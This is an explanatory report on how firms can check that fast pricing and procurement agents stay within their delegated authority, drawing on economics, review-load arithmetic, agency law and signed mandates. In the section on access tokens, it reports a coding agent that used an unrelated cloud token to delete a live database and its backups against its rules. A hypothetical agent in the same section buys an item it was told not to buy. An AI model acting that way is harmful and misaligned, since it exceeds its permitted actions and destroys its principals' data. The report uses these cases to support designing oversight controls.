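# Verifying that fast autonomous agents act within their delegated authority

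## Background: agents, fast loops and delegated authority

Firms act mostly through people. A buyer can order stock and a category manager can mark down last season's coats without asking the board, because the firm has given each of them authority within some limit. The firm then needs a way to confirm that they stayed within that limit. Firms are now starting to give similar work to AI agents, which can act hundreds of times in the minute a manager would need to read one request. The usual ways of confirming that people stayed within their authority do not work at that speed without changes.

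*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments on behalf of a principal. In practice, an agent is usually a large language model, which does the reasoning and outputs text, and an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model the goal, the current state and a list of tools. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again.

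Such a request, known as a tool call, names a function and the values to run it with, for instance "set price" with an item number and $18.90. Software other than the model receives the request and carries it out, and that software can first check the request against a rule. Automated checking of agents depends on this step between the request and its effect. An agent can bypass the check if it has a second way to act, such as a password to the pricing database or a tool that runs any code the model writes.

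The examples from here on use an invented retailer with two agents, and all the numbers are illustrative. The pricing agent reads competitors' prices, sales and stock levels, and makes 600 price changes a minute in the online shop, or ten a second. The procurement agent monitors stock and orders more from suppliers. It acts far less often, but a single order can cost the retailer more than thousands of small price changes.

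Both are speed-bound agents, meaning agents whose work loses much of its value if each action waits for a person. By the time someone responds, a competitor's price may have changed again or a supplier may have sold the stock. The retailer is the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent's delegated authority is the set of actions the principal has permitted it to take. Verification here means establishing, from evidence the agent cannot alter, whether a given action belonged to that set. A verified loop is a cycle of observing, deciding and acting in which such a check accompanies every action.

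### When an action commits the firm

A price change takes effect in the shop as soon as the pricing system accepts the tool call, but it does not usually create a contract. English and American courts generally treat a displayed price as an invitation to customers to make an offer. The customer's order is the offer, and the retailer's terms of sale often specify when the retailer accepts it, such as when it confirms dispatch. The retailer can refuse a sale at a mistaken price until then, but the time may be very short because checkout software often accepts orders automatically. Cancelling several hundred accepted orders also loses the retailer money and goodwill. Consumer law on misleading prices can apply to the displayed price even if nobody buys.

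A purchase order is more often an offer by the buyer, which the supplier accepts by confirming it or shipping the goods. But sending the order may conclude the deal if the supplier has already made a firm quotation, or if a framework contract obliges it to fill whatever the retailer orders. Even when confirmation is needed, a supplier with automated systems may give it within seconds. The cautious assumption for both agents is therefore that the firm is committed once the tool call succeeds, because it cannot count on stopping the consequences after that.

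The firm may be bound even when the agent lacked permission. The law of agency, which developed for human representatives, recognises apparent authority, which is authority that an outsider reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did. A supplier that has filled the procurement agent's orders for a year has some grounds for that belief. How far courts will extend the doctrine to software is less settled.

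### Four questions about one action

People who ask whether an agent "behaved properly" may be asking any of four questions, and an action can pass three and fail the fourth.

| Question | Standard | A failure on this question alone (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Was it authorised? | The permission that the principal gave | The procurement agent orders more kettles than its limit allows, and they all sell at a profit |
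| Was it what the principal intended? | What the principal wanted, stated or not | The pricing agent clears slow stock, as instructed, and sells off a line that the firm meant to relaunch |
| Was it lawful? | The law where the action takes effect | The pricing agent varies grocery prices, as the firm wished, in a state that forbids it |
| Was it a good decision? | What a competent person would have done with care | The procurement agent orders within its limit from a demand report that counts every sale twice |

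The legal example is plausible. Maryland has passed a law against dynamic pricing in grocery stores, according to Modern Retail's *Pricing tactics come under scrutiny in the age of AI*, and a retailer cannot authorize anyone to break it.

Intention is the hardest of the four to determine. Shahidi and colleagues argue that a principal cannot specify every case an agent might meet. Failures result because the principal may be unable to state its preferences fully or consistently, or because the agent may misread what the principal did state. They expect better models to reduce misreading, but the principal's difficulty in stating its preferences may persist. If they are right, a firm cannot wait for more capable agents to close the gap between what it permitted and what it wanted.

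The rest of this report is mainly about authorisation. Whether an action was authorised is a narrower question than whether it was intended, legal or a good decision, and a machine can often answer it at the moment of action if the firm has written its limits in a form that software can evaluate. Verifying authority does not answer the other three questions, which are harder to settle quickly because intention is partly in somebody's head, legality can depend on a court's judgement, and the quality of a decision may become clear only when the stock fails to sell.

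### How firms controlled delegation before agents

Firms have long set approval limits by rank. For example, a buyer may commit up to $5,000 alone, a department head may commit up to $50,000, and anything larger goes to the finance director. Under separation of duties, different people request a purchase, approve it, receive the goods and pay the supplier, so a fraud needs at least two of them. In three-way matching, the accounts department compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and pays only if quantities and prices agree within a small tolerance. This catches invoices for goods that nobody ordered or that never arrived, but not a foolish order that the supplier delivered and billed correctly.

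All of this takes labour. Lemvigh‑Müller, a Danish wholesaler, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers, and around 60% of the confirmations come back as unstructured documents such as PDFs. Staff used to compare them with the orders by hand, and a change could take hours or days to show up across the company (SAP, *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller*, 2026). The hypothetical pricing agent would make 175,000 price changes in under five hours.

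The older controls implicitly depend on human pace. A limit on each order also limits total spending, because a person can prepare only so many orders a day. A buyer with a $5,000 limit who manages 20 orders a day can commit at most $100,000 a day. Software that places one order a second can commit that much in 20 seconds without exceeding the same limit on any order.

Approval by a second person has a similar problem. If each price change takes 30 seconds to review, the retailer would need 300 reviewers working without a break to keep up with its pricing agent. The retailer could have a second agent approve the changes, but separation of duties works because two people bring different knowledge and different motives. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same faulty data may well make the same mistake.

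Matching happens days or weeks after the order, a delay that matters less when the buyer has placed only a few dozen orders in the meantime. Matching cannot check price changes, because they produce no delivery note or supplier's invoice.

### What pricing and procurement agents do in 2026

Accounts of how much authority these agents hold differ widely, and the strongest claims tend to come from outside the firms that use them. Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, wrote in a note on Mondaq that Walmart uses agentic AI for autonomous inventory replenishment and re-routing, and that Flexport, a freight forwarder, lets agents manage about 40% of its forwarding operations autonomously. The note gives no source for either claim.

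The two companies' own claims are more modest. According to Flexport's *AI agents that automate customs, cut costs, and remove friction*, its optimisation agent evaluates every booking, and its recommendations go to the customer "for approval and execution". Flexport does apply customers' own routing rules automatically, which is closer to ordinary automation. Its chief executive, Ryan Petersen, told The Loadstar, a freight news outlet, that AI review of customs entries had cut the error rate from 1.8% to 0.2%. The 40% figure appears in neither source, so it is best to treat it as unconfirmed.

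Walmart writes that its agents help anticipate demand, decide where to keep inventory and coordinate delivery. It does not say that they place orders without approval. Walmart's *Everyday affordability* states that its digital shelf labels show only prices that have already passed through a centralised approval process, and that machine learning supports pricing decisions "within established controls".

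Other retailers also describe their pricing tools as advisory. McDonald's says its tool makes recommendations and franchisees decide what to charge. Gap speaks of "more informed markdown decisions" in The Straits Times' *AI tools help brands curb Black Friday deals, from clothes to skincare* (2026). The Very Group, a British online retailer with over 200,000 products, has signed a three-year agreement for an agentic pricing system that its supplier, UiPath (2026), says "supports decision-making".

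Such statements deserve some scepticism, because AI pricing has become contentious. McDonald's was responding to a Reuters investigation, and the US Federal Trade Commission proposed an enforcement policy on personalised pricing in August. Retailers have good reason to stress that people remain in charge, while software vendors have reason to stress the opposite.

Procurement agents seem to have gone further, at least in talking to suppliers. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes Duvo.ai, a European company whose system estimates what a product should cost and tells the supplier, on the retailer's behalf, whether it accepts the proposed price. If the supplier is angry or turns down too many offers, the system passes the case to the retailer. "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous," Duvo.ai's chief executive said.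 Pactum says Walmart uses its negotiation agent to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds Maersk and Vodafone as users of AI negotiators and calls the resulting terms binding, but it includes no statement from Walmart, Maersk or Vodafone.

Elsewhere, a person still decides whether to commit to what an agent proposes. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that GrubMarket's new agent for food distributors prepares purchase orders from supplier documents, and that staff can review each draft before creating an order. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology executives and procurement specialists for its 2026 study and found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. When asked about organisational barriers, 71% of respondents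 named trust in autonomous decision-making, 53% accountability for agents' actions and 48% the auditability of decisions. The survey covers technology purchasing, so it is only indirect evidence about retail stock.

The invented retailer lets its agents act without step-by-step approval, which puts it ahead of most deployments that firms describe in public. Judging by BCG's figures, doubts about control seem to be one thing holding other firms back.

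### Checks before, during and after an action

Checking an action before it happens requires an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that the action must pass through to take effect. For the pricing agent, this could be the program that receives its tool calls and is the only one allowed to write to the price database. The program can allow a change, refuse it, or escalate it by holding it for a person or a slower check. A check at this stage can keep a wrong price from reaching customers, but it can use only what the firm knows at that moment.

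Checks during the run examine the stream of actions, so they can detect problems that inspecting a single call would miss. One price cut of 8% may be ordinary, but a thousand such cuts within two minutes suggest that a data feed has broken. The firm can respond by stopping the agent, but some of the wrong prices will already be live.

After the event, the firm works from the audit trail, which records in order the actions taken, the authority relied on and the checks made. It can take its time and use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as a delivery note or a customer's complaint. It can correct a price, claim money back, find out who granted an authority that was too wide, and reduce the scope of that authority.

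Whether a check comes early or late depends on the commitment in question. Three-way matching comes after the order has bound the retailer to its supplier but before the retailer pays, so it can still stop the payment. The pricing agent's work has no such second stage, because customers can buy as soon as the price is live. A later check can only limit the loss or repair some of it.

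## Why the speed of checking limits the speed of the firm

How large a loss becomes depends on how fast the agent acts and how soon the firm notices that something is wrong. The case for fast checking has four steps:

1. Acting faster earns the firm more money.
2. If a person must approve every action, the agent can go no faster than that person.
3. If nobody checks, a fault costs more the faster the agent acts.
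4. A firm can therefore safely use only as much speed as it can verify.

Studies of online pricing give some support to the claim that speed is profitable, but they compare weeks with days and hours, not minutes with seconds. The claims about approval and losses follow largely from arithmetic, and evidence from software companies shows what can happen when approval falls behind. The conclusion that the speed of checking limits the speed of the firm needs a qualification, because a firm can also limit its losses by giving the agent less authority.

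### What faster pricing earns

Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of over-the-counter allergy drugs at five large American online retailers (Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens) from April 2018 to October 2019. The paper does not identify which results belong to which retailer. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week. For identical products at the same time, the daily pricer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly pricers charged about 30% more.

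This association does not prove that speed is profitable. The data contain prices, not profits, and a low price may mean a thin margin. Causation could also run the other way, since a retailer that competes on price has more reason to invest in fast pricing software. With only five firms, any other trait of the fastest one, such as the customers it attracts, could produce the same pattern. Brown and MacKay tested one rival explanation, shipping and distribution costs, and concluded that it accounted for little of the gap, but they acknowledge that differences in demand might account for more.

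Brown and MacKay also built a model of how speed could raise profits. In the model, a slow retailer knows that a fast rival will respond to whatever price it posts, so it gains less from a price cut and keeps its price higher. The fast retailer can then undercut it and still charge more than it would if both had set their prices at the same time. When they fitted the model to the five retailers, the fastest one earned 22% more than it would have with simultaneous pricing. That estimate depends on the model being right about how speed affects pricing, on market shares inferred largely from Google searches, and on the assumption that all five retailers have the same costs.

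Judging by the model, the gains from speed shrink quickly against a slow rival. Suppose one retailer sets its price weekly and the other can change its price *n* times a week. If customers arrive evenly, the slow retailer's new price competes with the rival's old price for 1/*n* of the week and with the rival's response for the remaining (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 86% of the week if the rival prices daily and 99.4% if it prices hourly. Pricing every second could add at most the last 0.6%. A faster system would gain more against rivals that also price hourly, but the fast retailers in the data responded more slowly than that, making their extra price changes over the two or three days after a weekly pricer's move.

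Ellison, Snyder and Zhang (2018), in *Costs of Managerial Attention and Activity as a Source of Sticky Prices*, studied small retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a price-comparison website, in 2000 and 2001, when managers still set prices by hand. The managers rarely changed prices at weekends, even though the market stayed open. From the timing of the changes, Ellison and colleagues estimated that each check of the market by a manager cost a typical retailer about $68, and that entering a new price cost practically nothing.

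They then simulated what one retailer would gain if both costs fell to zero. Its profit on a single product rose by more than $1,500 a month, from $6,070. About half of the gain came from saved managerial costs and the rest from better-timed prices. This is stronger evidence that automation raises profit than a comparison of price levels, but the simulation assumes that rivals continue to behave as before. The estimates also depend on other assumptions. When Ellison and colleagues halved the assumed profit from selling upgrades, the estimated cost of checking the market fell from $68 to $26.

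Even with no managerial costs, the simulated retailer changed its price only about once a day, because its rivals were still slow, a price cut could provoke them, and Pricewatch listed prices in whole dollars. In another simulation, watching the market was free but each price change cost $68. Profit still rose, to $6,496 a month, because the retailer could watch constantly and change its price only when it was worthwhile. Watching the market often seems to have been more valuable than changing the price often.

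So neither study gives a retailer reason to reprice a kettle every second. A retailer may still need hundreds of price changes a minute, because it sells so many products. The fastest retailer in Brown and MacKay's data averaged 1.89 changes per product per day. At that rate, a catalogue of 200,000 products, roughly the size of the Very Group's, would need 378,000 changes a day, or about 260 a minute. The invented retailer's 600 a minute would be about four changes per product per day for a catalogue that size (illustrative). Delaying any one of those changes by a few minutes might do little harm, but there are far more of them than people can review.

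### What happens when people must approve

If each change takes 30 seconds to review, the pricing agent creates 300 minutes of review work every minute, which is why the illustrative example needs 300 reviewers at a time. Covering all 24 hours takes 1,200 people if each can review for six hours a day. Even with that many people, each change would still take at least 30 seconds to approve, and about 300 changes would be under review at any moment.

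Three hundred reviewers is a minimum, because requests arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from request to approval is the average review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If reviews average 30 seconds, approval takes an average of one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, five minutes at 90% and 25 minutes at 98%. A large team handles bursts better than a single reviewer, but it also needs spare capacity.

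People can still review exceptions. Three reviewers could examine 1% of the pricing agent's changes, as long as something else selects which changes they should review.

Software companies have already run into this problem with code written by AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

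The company roughly met its target, but human review did not keep up. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive a human approval with no comment.

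Human approval slowed the company down somewhat. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same developers. But the company soon let more of the work bypass its reviewers. Anyone who relies on human approval to hold back a fast agent will probably face similar pressure to weaken that approval.

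It is less clear whether the change did harm. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but they point out that this measure misses many defects, outages, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The case also concerns code rather than prices or orders, at one company with unusually generous AI budgets.

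Giving reviewers AI tools may not be enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded developers may have been the keenest to try the tools. The strategies developers found most helpful included better organisational support for review and having code authors and automated tools deal with problems before a colleague sees the code.

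Checking authority should be easier to automate than reviewing code, because a machine can tell whether a price is below an approved minimum with one comparison, while assessing a program's design takes judgement. The experience of software companies is a good guide to what happens to overloaded reviewers, but machines can probably check more here than they can in code review.

Requiring approval can cost an organization money even when its work moves at human speed. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021) ran a field experiment with about 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. They shifted authority from the officials who monitored purchases to some of the officers who made them. The officers with more autonomy paid about 9% less, with no fall in quality. The effect was stronger where the monitoring official tended to delay approvals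 until the end of the financial year.

The experiment shows that a check can cost more than it saves, which is useful evidence for delegation. But it provides little evidence about checks that take milliseconds. The delays in Punjab were long, and the buyers were people who knew the local suppliers, so the 9% should not be taken as an estimate of what a procurement agent would save.

### How speed multiplies the loss

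Exposure is the loss that can build up before the firm detects wrong actions and stops them. To estimate it, start with the number of actions per minute and multiply by the share that are wrong. This gives wrong actions per minute. Multiplying by the average loss from each one gives dollars per minute, and multiplying by the time the fault continues gives the total:

**exposure = actions per minute × share wrong × loss per wrong action × (detection delay + stopping time)**

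The detection delay runs from the first wrong action until the firm notices. The stopping time runs from then until the last wrong action takes effect. Suppose a broken data feed makes every one of the pricing agent's changes wrong, at an average loss of $5. If the fault continues for 30 minutes, the exposure is 600 × 1 × $5 × 30, or $90,000. If the retailer notices and stops the agent within two seconds, the exposure is $100. The table also includes a milder fault that affects only one change in a hundred.

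| Time from first wrong action to stop | Every action wrong | 1% of actions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | $100 | $1 |
| 1 minute | $3,000 | $30 |
| 30 minutes | $90,000 | $900 |
| 8 hours | $1,440,000 | $14,400 |

*Illustrative: 600 actions a minute, $5 lost on each wrong one.*

The milder fault, a feed that misreads one brand's prices, looks harmless in any one row and tends to be harder to notice than a total failure. It would cost $90,000 if it went undetected for 50 hours.

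A person working from the same broken feed would make the same mistakes, but at one change a minute the loss after half an hour would be $150. The danger comes from combining a fast agent with a detection delay measured in clock time, such as the wait for a manager to look at a dashboard or for a daily report to arrive. Speed lets more errors accumulate during that delay, although it does not make any single action more likely to be wrong. One example is from 2012, when faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes.

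Suppose instead that software counts the wrong actions, and that it can recognise a wrong price and stops the agent immediately after the twentieth. The loss is 20 × $5, or $100, whether the agent takes two seconds or two hours to make those errors. Speed multiplies losses when actions go unchecked, but it need not when the check keeps pace with the agent, apart from losses caused by whatever the agent does while it is being stopped.

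The formula gives only a first estimate because it assumes that losses add up. This overstates the damage if the agent overwrites a wrong price before anybody buys, and understates it if shoppers share news of a bargain, because the loss per wrong price then rises with time. The $5 also has to include losses from sales at wrong prices that stay live after the agent stops.

Suppose the procurement agent places six orders an hour and each wrong order costs $2,000 in surplus stock. If every order is wrong, the firm loses $200 a minute, compared with $3,000 a minute for the pricing agent. Over an eight-hour night, that still comes to $96,000 (illustrative figures). A slow agent can do as much harm as a fast one if each action is large and nobody checks its work until morning.

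### Why a firm may skip the checking anyway

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a reason why firms might not hold their agents back until checking catches up. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

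The costs of automation and verification divide work into four zones. When automation is cheap, firms can automate safely if they can also afford verification. If they cannot, the work falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". The other two zones contain tasks that are still hard to automate, which people keep whether or not they are easy to verify.

A firm in the runaway risk zone can profit by deploying an agent unchecked, even when this is wasteful overall, because it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the harm. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a task is worth $1 to the firm, the agent costs one cent and a full check costs 50 cents. Without the check, there is a 2% chance of $40 in damage, or 80 cents on average. The firm bears a quarter of that, and its customers and suppliers bear the rest. The firm makes 49 cents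 with the check and 79 cents without it, but the net benefit to everyone together without the check is only 19 cents.

The theoretical model shows what would follow if the two costs behave as Catalini and colleagues assume. It does not measure how many firms deploy unchecked agents or what that costs. The decline in human code review is consistent with the model, but it would also be expected at a company that had correctly judged automated review to be good enough.

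For checking authority, the most doubtful assumption is that verification must always take human time. If a person has to judge each price, the invented retailer's pricing agent clearly belongs in the runaway risk zone. If the retailer has written down a minimum price for each product, an ordinary program can compare each price with that minimum for almost nothing, and at least that part of the work becomes safe to automate. A person still has to decide whether the minimum is sensible, but only when it changes.

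A second AI system is a riskier checker, because it may repeat the agent's mistakes. Murray's MIT Sloan article, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports the researchers' warning that the second system's approval can then create a false sense of confidence. A fixed rule does not share the agent's reasoning, but it will make the same mistake if both use the same wrong cost figure.

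### How much speed is safe

Rearranging the exposure formula turns the argument's conclusion into a number. If the firm decides how much it can afford to lose in one incident, the fastest safe rate is:

**actions per minute = acceptable loss ÷ (share wrong × loss per wrong action × (detection delay + stopping time))**

Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer will accept a $10,000 loss and plans for the worst case, in which every change is wrong. If it takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, the agent can safely make 67 changes a minute. If it takes one minute, the agent can make 2,000. At the agent's actual rate of 600 changes a minute, the retailer has three minutes and 20 seconds. The firm's safe speed therefore depends on how fast it can check, and halving the time it takes to notice and stop doubles that speed.

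Some faults take longer to detect than others, and the slow ones limit the firm's speed most. The retailer might notice prices below cost in two seconds but take a day to discover that its cost figures are wrong. If it used two seconds as its detection delay, it would calculate a safe speed that is too high. It should work out the limit separately for each kind of fault and keep to the lowest.

The formula also shows that a firm can reduce its exposure by limiting the loss from each wrong action, as well as by checking faster, so the claim that it can use only as much speed as it can verify is too strong. If the retailer lets the agent move prices only slightly, so that the average loss falls from $5 to 50 cents, it has 33 minutes to react instead of three. However, the agent may then be unable to match a rival's sale.

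Whether the extra speed is worth having depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that fast pricing earns the retailer an additional $400 a day and a total failure happens once every 200 days. With a 30-minute response, failures cost an average of $450 a day, and the retailer would do better to slow down. With a two-second response, they cost an average of 50 cents a day, so fast pricing is profitable even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

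### When speed is not worth having

One objection is that much of the profit from speed comes at somebody else's expense. The clearest evidence is from stock trading. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied London Stock Exchange message data that included failed attempts to trade, so they could see both the winners and losers of each race. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, races happened about once a minute per share, typically lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and made up about 20% of trading volume. Aquilina and co-authors estimated that a market design without such races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

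This weakens the case that speed benefits society, but a firm may still have to keep up with its rivals. If anything, a race makes the problem worse, because each competitor is tempted to save time by checking less. Retailers are under less time pressure than traders. Shoppers compare prices over minutes or days, so a 50-millisecond check that would lose a trading race would make no noticeable difference to an online shop.

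Fast pricing may also raise prices for everyone. In Brown and MacKay's fitted model, average prices are 5.2% higher than if the five retailers set prices simultaneously, the retailers' combined profits are 9.6% higher, and consumer surplus (the standard measure of what consumers gain from buying) is 4.1% lower. These effects don't require collusion between pricing agents, because the slower retailers have less reason to cut their prices. The result may not extend far beyond allergy drugs, but it is a serious argument against assuming that faster pricing means better prices for shoppers.

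Verification does not resolve that objection, because an agent can stay within its authority on every change and still help to keep prices high. Brown and MacKay suggest that governments could bar pricing algorithms from using rivals' prices or limit how often firms change them, and note that Austria and Australia have applied frequency rules to petrol prices. Under a frequency rule, the retailer would have to limit its pricing agent's speed however well it could check the agent's work.

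The most serious objection to the argument is that much procurement is not limited by speed. Reviewing each of Lemvigh‑Müller's 175,000 purchase orders a year for thirty seconds would take about 1,460 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about nine people, which would be a significant but feasible expense. For a firm that buys from regular suppliers on contracts lasting months, the time saved by removing human approval may be worth very little.

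The invented retailer's procurement agent is in a similar position during the day. At six orders an hour and five minutes per review, approval would take half of one person's time (illustrative). The agent becomes speed-bound when a supplier's offer expires within minutes, or when it orders at night while the reviewer is asleep. The retailer could pay for night cover, accept some empty shelves, or decide which orders are small and routine enough for the agent to place alone.

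## Proving what authority the agent was given

A retailer that lets its procurement agent place small orders on its own must be able to show which orders that permission covers. This can be difficult even for one cheap purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a shopper who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the shopper disputes the charge, the seller shows that the order came through her account, the agent's provider produces her instruction not to buy, and the payment service shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but they don't connect the charge to the task she gave the agent.

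The invented retailer could end up in the same dispute. If a manager asks the procurement agent to collect quotes for kettles and the agent orders the kettles instead, the supplier can point to a valid login and a complete order, and the retailer can point to the manager's message. Neither company has a record that covers both the order and the message.

### What an access token shows

Many online services let software act for a customer through OAuth, a standard for delegating access without sharing a password. The customer logs in once and approves a list of permissions, such as viewing and placing orders. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the software sends with each request. The service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its permissions include the kind of action requested.

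In the shirt case, the token passes all of these checks. The shopper may have approved it weeks earlier, and it allows the agent to place orders. The retailer never sees her instruction not to buy, because that stays with the agent's provider. The token is evidence that she once let this software order through her account, but not that she wanted this shirt.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar real incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company had given a coding agent explicit safety rules. In April 2026, while trying to fix a login problem, the agent found a cloud access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume. This erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access that the token gave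 it.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower tokens that include structured details, such as an amount and a payee. But someone still has to issue a token that matches the task, and the service receiving it has to check those details.

Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place to settle such disputes:

1. A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the particular agent at a particular time, and the task.
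2. The task has its own limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase".
3. A reference number, unique to the task, appears in the records of every company involved.
4. The company receiving a request checks it against the limits before acting.
5. Each company keeps tamper-evident records, meaning that later alteration can be detected.

Only the fourth, which depends on the first two, would have stopped the purchase of a shirt that nobody ordered. Without it, the companies would only have thorough records of the purchase. Anyone who sees the reference number can copy it, so the number gives no permission by itself, and the provider has to include it in a signed record with the limits.

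Luitel proposes that the user approve a structured version of the request before the agent starts. This works for buying one shirt, but a retailer can't approve hundreds of price changes a minute, so it has to approve a standing set of limits that covers many actions. That brings back some of the original problem, because a permission signed on Monday may not reflect what the manager wants on Thursday. Narrow limits and early expiry make this mismatch less likely but don't rule it out.

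### Why a firm may be bound by an act it never authorised

The leading English explanation of actual and apparent authority is Lord Justice Diplock's judgment in *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director of a property company hired architects as if he were its managing director. The board had never appointed him to that post, but it knew he was acting in it and let him continue. When the architects sued for their fees, the Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay.

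Diplock treated the two kinds of authority as separate relationships. Actual authority comes from an agreement between the principal and the agent, which the outsider is not a party to. Apparent authority comes from the principal representing to the outsider that the agent has authority, and the outsider relying on that. The representation can be made through conduct, as the board's was, but it has to come from the principal or from someone with actual authority to make it, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission.

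Suppose the procurement agent may spend up to $5,000 on an order. It once placed an $8,000 order with a supplier, and the retailer paid without comment. Now it places another $8,000 order with the same supplier. The agent has no actual authority for this order, but the supplier can reasonably argue that the agent had apparent authority. The $5,000 limit in the retailer's files is little help, because the supplier never saw it. If the supplier had received the limit with the order, it would struggle to argue that it believed the agent could spend more. A firm therefore needs to show outsiders its limits if it wants those limits to protect it against them.

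These rules fit software awkwardly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, comments that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the kettle order is the retailer's own message. The supplier does not need to rely on apparent authority to enforce it, and the retailer may have to argue that the order was a mistake.

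That argument can be hard to win. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by software on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. A fault at Quoine had left its order book almost empty, so B2C2's trading program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such conditions and sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The buyers were customers whose positions Quoine's system was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that the reversal broke its contract with B2C2.

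Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, a defence that depended on whether B2C2 knew of the other side's error. Because a program has no state of mind, the majority looked at the programmer's. It reasoned that the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same inputs, and found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit a mistake he foresaw. Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed the reversal, because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

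It is unclear how the majority's reasoning would apply to a language model, which can respond differently to the same input and may choose a price that no programmer considered. A court might look instead at the person who wrote the instructions, set the limits or was supposed to monitor the agent, who may be three different people. A dated record of who granted what authority would at least give the court evidence of a human decision.

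The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations template for national legislation, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, a supplier that normally receives orders for 400 kettles might be unable to enforce an order for 40,000. The template has legal force only where a legislature enacts it.

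The best-known recent official statement in the United States concerns liability for harm, not authority to make contracts. According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He suggested that developers who instruct agents would be liable, and said audit trails had shown systems carrying out the instructions they were given.

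Ferguson's account does not fit every case, since PocketOS's agent did break its written rules. Brinsa also notes that the remarks have no rule, statute or court decision behind them, and that "developer" could mean the company that builds the model, the one that builds the application, or the one that deploys it and supplies the passwords. The invented retailer would be the deployer and would want evidence of exactly what it had permitted. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails as a de facto federal standard for records of who authorised a task and within what limits. That is a prediction about enforcement, and although the FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over agent incidents, it had announced no formal action against either by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*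 (2026).

### The fields of a mandate

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of who granted which authority to which agent, within what limits and until when. The procurement agent's might look like this:

| Field | Content (illustrative) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Head of purchasing, identified by a company certificate | Identifies who is responsible for the grant |
| Agent | The agent's public key, software version and model version | Prevents other software from using the mandate |
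| Permitted actions | Request quotes, place orders | Excludes everything not listed |
| Limits | $5,000 per order, kitchen goods, three named suppliers | Restricts each permitted action |
| Validity | Monday 08:00 to Friday 18:00 | Ends the authority even if nobody remembers to |
| Revocation | An address for checking whether the grantor has withdrawn the mandate | Allows the authority to end early |
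| Signature | A value computed from all the other fields with the grantor's private key | Reveals any change to the other fields |

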